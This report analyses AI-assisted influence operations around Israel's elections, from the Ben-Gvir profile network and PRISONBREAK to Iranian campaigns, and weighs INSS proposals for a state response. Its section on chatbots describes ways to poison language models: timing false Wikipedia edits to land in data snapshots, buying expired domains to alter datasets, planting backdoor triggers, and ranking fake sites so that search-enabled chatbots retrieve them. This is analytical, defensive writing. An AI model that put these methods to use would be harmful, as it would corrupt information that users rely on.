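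FakeReporter published an apparent example in September 2026. *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) describes more than 100 profiles with AI-generated pictures that posed as Israelis and promoted Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party of National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir. They replied in large numbers to posts about him and his competitors, repeating one or two messages in many variations. They mostly targeted the right: Winter, Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich and the pro-Netanyahu television station Channel 14. When Smotrich campaigned for more Jewish settlement in the Negev and Galilee, the profiles called it a bluff and said he had remembered the issue only at election time.

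The generated pictures are the clearest sign of AI. FakeReporter only suspects that AI also wrote the replies, because the messages were so uniform. It says the profiles were all connected to a few genuine accounts tied to the party's campaign, and it links the network to the office of the campaign manager, Ofer Rosenbaum. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Itamar Ben-Gvir allegedly linked to bot army attacking his political rivals*, nobody has confirmed that the consulting firm operated the accounts. Ben-Gvir denied the findings, and his office, without offering evidence, called FakeReporter a radical left-wing group and said its backers received foreign money.

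If FakeReporter is right, this was domestic manipulation, which falls outside both Fridman's definition of foreign interference and the European term FIMI. Voters who read the replies cannot tell whether they are domestic or foreign, and researchers find it harder to tell without language mistakes as clues.

AI-assisted operations also originate in Israel. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, examines a network of more than 50 inauthentic X profiles that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The network, which Citizen Lab named PRISONBREAK, was created in 2023 but was almost inactive until January 2025. Its operators appear to have timed at least part of their activity to match the Israeli military campaign that June. One widely circulated video, which CyberScoop describes as probably altered with AI, showed people queuing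 at a cash machine and then rioting.

Citizen Lab assessed that an Israeli government body, or a private subcontractor working closely with one, most likely ran PRISONBREAK, but it did not name the operators. There is some precedent. According to Al-Monitor, FakeReporter said in 2024 that a covert Israeli campaign had used fictitious accounts to influence American lawmakers. Iran could call PRISONBREAK foreign interference by the test Fridman offers Israel, but the operation is outside INSS's current research field.

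### How a planted claim could reach a chatbot

Siman-Tov and Fridman argued in July 2026 that AI has also created a new target, the sources chatbots use to answer questions. An adversary may try to corrupt these sources because people increasingly get information from chatbots. Siman-Tov and Fridman see the threat shifting from disinformation campaigns towards this kind of corruption, though they still regard social networks as a primary arena. They give no measurements.

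Hershkovitz (2026) makes the technical argument in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from INSS's "Foreign Influence" project, which Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate support. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting an AI system's training data, or the model itself, to distort its output. Hershkovitz's formal definition covers only training, but he also discusses chatbots that search for documents while answering, a route that works differently.

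Suppose an operator invents a secret deal by an Israeli minister and publishes the story on fifty imitation news sites. The story can enter a model through training only if the developer's software collects it and it passes the developer's filters. It must also be frequent or distinctive enough to influence the model, which learns from everything else collected about the minister too. Later training, in which people rate or correct the model's answers, may weaken that influence.

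With live search, the chatbot turns a user's question into a query, retrieves a few pages and writes an answer from them. The model does not change. One of the fifty sites can influence the answer if it ranks high enough for the chatbot to retrieve it and the chatbot treats it as reliable.

| | Training data | Live web search |
|---|---|---|
| When the claim can appear | When the developer releases a newly trained model | As soon as the search tool finds the page |
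| What the operator needs | Enough text in the training collection | One page that ranks well for the question |
| How the developer removes it | Further training or a new model | Blocking or downgrading the site |

Experiments show that outsiders can get material into AI training data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich studied the copies of Wikipedia that developers use, which Wikipedia produces on a predictable schedule. An editor who inserts a false sentence just before a copy is made gets it into that copy, even if volunteers soon delete it from the live site. By a conservative estimate, this could affect 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's documents. The researchers also showed that about $60 could buy enough expired web addresses to replace 0.01 percent of a dataset that lists pages by address.

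Hershkovitz adds that a few hundred poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. Planting one is easier than spreading the story about the minister, because an invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else and so no other text contradicts it.

Hershkovitz's main real-world case is Pravda, a Russian-linked network of more than 180 fraudulent news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The Russian edition had 922 and the Ukrainian 580, so the others averaged about ten each. Hershkovitz concludes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", and reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warnings when asked about the network's content. But the missing warnings don't show that the chatbots repeated Pravda's claims, and he gives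 no rate at which they did. Even a repeated claim could have come from live search rather than training data. Elsewhere in the memorandum he calls attacks on the training of deployed language models "largely theoretical", which fits his evidence better.

A chatbot might also repeat propaganda because reliable coverage is scarce. If no established outlet has written about a rumour, a propaganda site may be the only page that matches a question about it. Hebrew speakers are more exposed to this than English speakers because the web has much less Hebrew content. Measuring only how often chatbots repeat planted claims cannot distinguish this explanation from successful poisoning, and the result will depend heavily on how obscure the questions are. Testers would need to ask about both well-covered and neglected subjects, with web search switched on and off. Errors that appear only on neglected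 subjects, and only with search on, would point to missing coverage rather than a corrupted model.

### Poisoning or editorial bias?

INSS has also published several studies of English Wikipedia by Shlomit Lir, a research fellow at the University of Haifa and Bar-Ilan University. In *The English Wikipedia as an Arena of the Anti-Israeli Struggle*, Lir (2025) argues that editors hostile to Israel often determine how the encyclopedia presents it. In *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning*, Lir (2026) argues that Wikipedia's biases also reach people who never open the site, because developers train AI models on it and ChatGPT often cites it.

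Lir's most detailed case is the Wikipedia editor Iskandar323, who made over 25,900 edits to articles in nearly twelve years. *The Lone Editor as a Source of Knowledge Bias Concerning Israel* (2026) examines selected edits and finds a consistent pattern of reframing, omitted context and changed wording. In her view, these edits made the Jewish connection to historical sites seem weaker and presented the conflict one-sidedly. Wikipedia's arbitration committee banned Iskandar323 in January 2026 by seven votes to five, according to the news agency JNS. It banned another editor, M.Bitton, unanimously in April. Lir told the agency that many of the biased edits remain in the articles.

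Iskandar323 was banned for breaking earlier restrictions on editing articles about the conflict. The ban is evidence of misconduct, but it does not establish that a particular article is biased or that anyone meant to influence AI systems. Lir also describes a network of about 100 editors who vote alike and support one another. People who share a political view may do that without instructions. Lir presents the 1991 Muslim Brotherhood memorandum as an early form of the strategy, but it does not connect these editors to the Brotherhood.

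People with no obvious hostility to Wikipedia share some of her concerns. Its co-founder Jimmy Wales objected in November 2025 that the article "Gaza Genocide" stated a disputed accusation as fact. But her measure of balance is open to dispute. She treats an indigenous people's return to its homeland as a balanced description of Zionism and settler colonialism as a radical one, although scholars argue about both. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's newspaper, observed that an earlier report by Lir did not seem intended as an academic publication.

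Hershkovitz distinguishes edits made specifically to shape a future model from manipulated text that a model absorbs during ordinary training. Lir's cases belong at most to the second group, and some may be disagreements about emphasis rather than manipulation. A developer can remove an invented news site from the training data without taking a political position, but correcting the article on Zionism would require deciding which account of it is right.

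## What happened around Israel's elections, and what defences does INSS propose?

In January 2019, three months before a parliamentary election, Shin Bet head Nadav Argaman warned that a foreign state might interfere in the vote. Netanyahu answered that Israel was prepared to thwart any cyber interference. Itai Brun and Siman-Tov objected in INSS's *Foreign Influence on Political Discourse* that his answer addressed a different problem. The Central Elections Committee, which runs Israel's elections, had begun to follow the National Cyber Directorate's guidelines for protecting voter lists and the reporting of results. A foreign campaign could change what Israelis argued about without disrupting those systems.

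Brun and Siman-Tov thought such a campaign could aim either to get a candidate or bloc elected or to use the election to deepen polarisation and make people doubt the result. They asked for a simulation, more checking by the platforms, warnings to the public and a joint task force that included civil society. They also wanted the parties to agree not to use fake accounts. Research for the State Comptroller later found signs that someone had used purchased and fictitious accounts on behalf of parties in that election and the two that followed. The parties denied it, and the researchers could not establish who was responsible.

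### The 2022 election

Three influence efforts accompanied Israel's November 2022 election. One urged the far-right parties on the joint Religious Zionism list to split, another tried to keep Arab citizens from voting, and the third spread "stolen election" claims that appeared to come from right-wing supporters. In *Foreign influence campaigns threaten trust in Israel’s elections*, published in The Jerusalem Post, Siman-Tov cites INSS research that attributes the second and third to Iranian actors.

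Officials have been more cautious. The Shin Bet told the State Comptroller that it had stopped several suspected foreign campaigns, whose profiles attacked certain candidates and presented not voting as a legitimate choice. A civil society group helped expose one set of Twitter profiles run by a foreign actor. The Comptroller's published account names no country and does not mention the fraud claims.

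The evidence of a foreign operation is therefore strongest for the campaign against voting, although only INSS links it to Iran. The attribution of the fraud claims depends on INSS alone. Siman-Tov does not list the call for a split among the Iranian efforts. Israeli rivals also had an obvious motive for it, since a party that runs alone may fall below the threshold for entering parliament.

### The 2026 election

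Citrinowicz (2026) writes in *How Iran is preparing to influence Israel's elections* that by July 2026 the Shin Bet's new director, David Zini, had told a Knesset committee that Iranian operations were under way. INSS presented a study five days before the vote of 27 October, in which Siman-Tov, Citrinowicz and four colleagues examined Iran, ISNAD and Russia's Doppelgänger. They monitored ISNAD on X themselves, using tools from the company Xpoz. They also drew on FakeReporter's documentation and on research by the companies Golden Owl, Alethea and ClearSky, so part of the study depends on other organisations' attributions.

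In the study, INSS distinguished attempts to influence the vote from the use of an election period to intensify existing campaigns, and placed most of the activity in the second category. The accounts exploited disputes over responsibility for the 7 October attack, the conscription of ultra-Orthodox men and trust in the country's leaders. INSS saw changing votes as a secondary aim, if an aim at all, and expected the campaigns to continue after the election. The two categories overlap, because a message that makes people despair of politics may also stop some of them from voting.

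INSS found no evidence that the three actors coordinated their work in Israel. Private coordination might leave no trace in public posts, but the actors could have chosen similar themes without it, because anyone who reads Israeli news can find the same disputes.

The study came out around the time FakeReporter exposed "Miriam Kozak", a profile it identified as foreign and possibly Iranian. The profile had over 20,000 followers on X and its posts received millions of views, a far larger audience than the Iranian networks of 2020–2022 had. "Kozak" also appeared to run a Facebook group that claimed to support the Knesset member Naama Lazimi and published inflammatory AI-generated material. X removed the profile only in mid-October, after FakeReporter complained. FakeReporter had complained of similar delays in 2025, when an Iranian-run fan group for a lawmaker stayed online despite repeated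 alerts to Meta, according to Ynet's *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*.

Rad (2026), in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say*, reports that the Shin Bet announced on 22 October that it had identified several accounts trying to influence the election and had them taken down. The agency did not name a country. Researchers warned that the most dangerous period might begin after the polls closed. In August, Siman-Tov had told Ifrah (2026), in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*, that a foreign actor need not change the result, because it is enough to make people think the election is rigged.

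FakeReporter told Ifrah that nearly a fifth of the disinformation campaigns it had identified got some of their information into the Israeli media as genuine news. The share among all campaigns may be lower, because campaigns that reach the news are easier to notice.

### Nine years without an owner

Israel's State Comptroller found in an audit published in July 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive policy on the threat and no authority in charge of the response. Officials had recognised the problem in 2017, and since then several agencies in turn had started work on it and then stopped.

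The State Comptroller found that the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, discussed it in 2017 and 2018 but did not follow through. The Intelligence Ministry then worked on it until the government closed the ministry in March 2024 without giving the task to anyone else. That August, the head of the National Cyber Directorate briefed Netanyahu, who asked for a proposal. The Directorate sent a plan to the prime minister's military secretary in September. When the Comptroller's office asked about it the following summer, Netanyahu's chief of staff replied that the plan had never reached the prime minister.

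The National Security Council told the Comptroller that it had dropped its own work because the Directorate was handling the matter. In August 2025 the Directorate, under a new head, decided to deal only with influence campaigns that grow out of cyberattacks, which left neither agency working on the wider problem.

Preparations for the election also started late. The Central Elections Committee met with several platforms between 2019 and 2022, but the State Comptroller found no further meetings up to August 2025. The Justice Ministry was still using principles it wrote in 2019, before generative AI became widely available. By early 2026 the Shin Bet had started preparing, and the committee was talking to the platforms again and planning a rapid-response team for election day. The Comptroller recommended that the National Security Council draft a government decision on how to lead the response.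 The council favoured a dedicated body under the Prime Minister's Office, with its own budget.

### The "conceptual failure"

Siman-Tov and Fridman support the new body but expect it to repeat the old failures unless the agencies first agree on what the threat is, what the response should achieve and who is responsible for each part. They think each institution has defined foreign interference as the kind of problem it already knows how to handle.

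Intelligence agencies look for hostile operators, attribute their activity and disrupt it. They have to protect their methods, so they cannot expose campaigns quickly or often enough to alert the public. They are also reluctant to monitor domestic politics, where foreign accounts hide.

The ministries responsible for public diplomacy want to answer influence operations with better messages. Siman-Tov and Fridman think this works in an honest competition between arguments, but not when an adversary deliberately pollutes the debate. A convincing government statement does not help readers tell which replies to it come from real people.

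Legal authorities and civil society groups try to find, label and remove false content. Labels help only if readers act on them, and exposure can help the people running a campaign. For example, a fake left-wing activist may anger the right for months, and once researchers expose the account, people have a reason to suspect real activists too. Siman-Tov and Fridman write that campaigns reach their goal "more often than not" only after exposure, but they give no count. The funeral wreath sent to Liri Elbag's family is a counterexample, since it caused a quarrel before anyone exposed its origin.

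The audit supports their diagnosis only in part. The Cyber Directorate withdrew partly because its mandate covers attacks on computer systems, not the content of public debate. But its 2024 plan already combined much of what Siman-Tov and Fridman ask for. It proposed three coordinating groups, one for intelligence and operations, one for public awareness and one for policy towards the platforms. The plan stalled because nobody approved or funded it. A better concept would not have got it from the military secretary's office to the prime minister, and agencies with different mandates are unlikely to agree on a concept until someone with authority requires them to.

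### Who should be in charge?

Siman-Tov and Fridman first propose making protection of the digital information environment a permanent part of national security strategy. This could be done in the national strategy that a June 2025 law requires the National Security Council to draft after a new government takes office. The State Comptroller recommended that this strategy cover foreign influence.

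Placing the coordinating body under the Prime Minister's Office is harder to defend, because the prime minister is usually a candidate. Under the Justice Ministry's 2019 principles, any arrangement must preserve public confidence that the sitting government is not interfering in election debate. When he asked the Cyber Directorate for its plan, Netanyahu himself warned that the work could lead to "taking over" public debate, or look as if it did.

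The National Emergency Authority recommended a security agency, which might seem more neutral, although some former intelligence chiefs had voiced doubts at INSS in 2024. Siman-Tov and Fridman accept the Comptroller's placement and ask for transparency and public oversight, but do not say who would provide that oversight.

A prime minister would find it harder to use the new body against opponents if the chair of the Central Elections Committee, a Supreme Court justice, had to approve its actions during a campaign. Prosecutors already coordinate with the chair on their requests to platforms about unfair influence on an election. France offers a partial precedent for placing the body under the prime minister, since VIGINUM, its service against foreign digital interference, belongs to a secretariat that answers to the prime minister. VIGINUM also publishes analyses that outsiders can examine.

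Siman-Tov considers the fear of meddling in domestic politics the main obstacle to an Israeli response. He argues that the state should act against foreign manipulation but stay out of domestic manipulation, however offensive. Officials often cannot tell the two apart. In 2022 the State Attorney's cyber department, which asks platforms to remove illegal content, said that in doubtful cases it would presume the source was Israeli and senior prosecutors would decide what to do. This presumption protects political speech, but also well-disguised foreign operators.

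### Platforms and anonymity

Israel has no general regulation of online platforms. The cyber department can report a post, but the platform decides whether to remove it. Security bodies and ministries sent the department about 8,600 removal requests in 2021 and more than 106,000 in 2024, an increase the State Comptroller links to the war. Platforms failed to act on roughly 15 to 25 percent of the requests the department passed on. The department does not count requests about foreign influence separately, so their outcome is unknown.

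INSS wants regulation to address inauthentic distribution and the algorithms that promote content. After the 2022 election, Justice Yitzhak Amit, who chaired the Central Elections Committee that year, proposed extending transparency duties and regulating bots, fake profiles and groups that conceal their connection to a party. Israeli law already requires those behind election propaganda to identify themselves, including on social media. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, secured a clause in a proposed elections law that would require AI-generated campaign content to be labelled. These duties can restrain Israeli parties, but Iranian operators will ignore them.

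Stricter identity rules would threaten anonymous speech. A soldier who criticises the army or an ultra-Orthodox woman who criticises her community may need a pseudonym. The text of a message also doesn't show whether it is legitimate. The State Comptroller points out that a call to join a lawful demonstration is legitimate from an Israeli but not from a foreigner posing as one.

A rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour would do less damage. Meta already has one, and it applies to foreign and local operators alike, whatever they post. People could keep their pseudonyms, and officials would not have to judge opinions. Such a rule may still miss a single carefully built persona.

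The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok to examine whether it had met that duty in Romania's presidential election. The Act puts responsibility on the company that runs the recommendation system, while Israeli officials have to ask for the removal of individual posts.

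The Romanian case also shows the limits of European practice. The Commission did not open its investigation until eleven days after Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round. The court cited opaque use of digital technology and AI, and undeclared campaign money. VIGINUM later described how recruited influencers and accounts prepared in advance were used together to manipulate a platform's algorithm. The State Comptroller calls the annulment the most prominent example of the damage foreign influence can do. But much of that damage came from the annulment itself, because cancelling an election greatly helps an actor who wants citizens to distrust elections.

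### Paying the watchdogs and preparing the public

Siman-Tov and Fridman want the state to treat civil society groups and universities as formal partners and give them steady funding, access to technology and official recognition. These groups already do much of the monitoring, yet the State Comptroller found that they have no official channel for reporting a suspected campaign. The defence ministry's research directorate suggested giving them a larger, regulated role, partly to reduce potential harm to privacy.

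The main risk is to their independence. A group that depends on government money may hesitate to expose a network that helps the government, and politicians already accuse FakeReporter of partisanship. INSS also has an interest in the proposal, since its sector would receive the money and the Intelligence Ministry commissioned a 2023 study from INSS and FakeReporter. Multi-year grants from a body that ministers do not control would reduce the problem, but Siman-Tov and Fridman do not specify the terms. Official recognition would also give more weight to any mistaken attributions, so it should come with published evidence and a way for wrongly accused users to appeal.

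Siman-Tov and Fridman also recommend "inoculation", teaching people how manipulation works before they encounter it. Unlike a correction, this does not require officials to find each false claim first. Israeli schools offer such lessons, but most are optional. The State Comptroller reported that Fake or Not, an educational site the Education Ministry ran with several partners, drew only about 9,000 visits in a year and a half. He wants the subject to be compulsory from an early age.

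Lessons that teach pupils to be suspicious can also make them doubt true reports. A former chair of the Central Elections Committee warned that if anything can be faked, voters may stop believing anything, so a good course would also teach pupils how to confirm that a report is true. The audit includes figures on how many people saw various awareness campaigns, but none on whether they became better at recognising manipulation.

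### When to warn, and how much to spend

Officials may give an influence campaign a larger audience by announcing it. The Shin Bet still publishes what it can about such campaigns, because it wants people to recognise and report similar ones. The State Comptroller accepts both arguments and asks for rules on when officials should make a campaign public.

The Cyber Directorate had already drafted criteria for warning the public: a campaign had to endanger lives, threaten to cause widespread panic or harm the population's resilience. In September 2024, for instance, Iran and Hezbollah sent about five million text messages with a false order to enter shelters. A quick denial could not have made that campaign much bigger. Publicity could, however, give a fake profile with a few hundred followers a larger audience, and the authorities can report it to the platform without a press release. The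 resilience criterion is too vague, because it could justify publicising almost any campaign.

All these measures cost money, and nobody has shown how much harm they would prevent. The Cyber Directorate told the State Comptroller in 2025 that neither governments nor researchers had an accepted model for assessing the damage from influence operations. One Israeli security agency judged that Israelis' online debate was already so polarised that foreign influence could do relatively little extra harm, except during elections. The Comptroller also cites research on the 2016 American election. That research estimated that at least 32 million Twitter users saw material from a Russian operation, but found no significant link between seeing it and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

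He replies that the threat is too serious to ignore and that small effects may accumulate over years. This is possible, but the same argument could justify almost any budget. Siman-Tov and Fridman's proposal to develop measures of threat and resilience is more useful. The Comptroller suggests examining what people believe, feel and do. Surveys before and after an election would cost little compared with a new agency and would help show whether the agency was needed.
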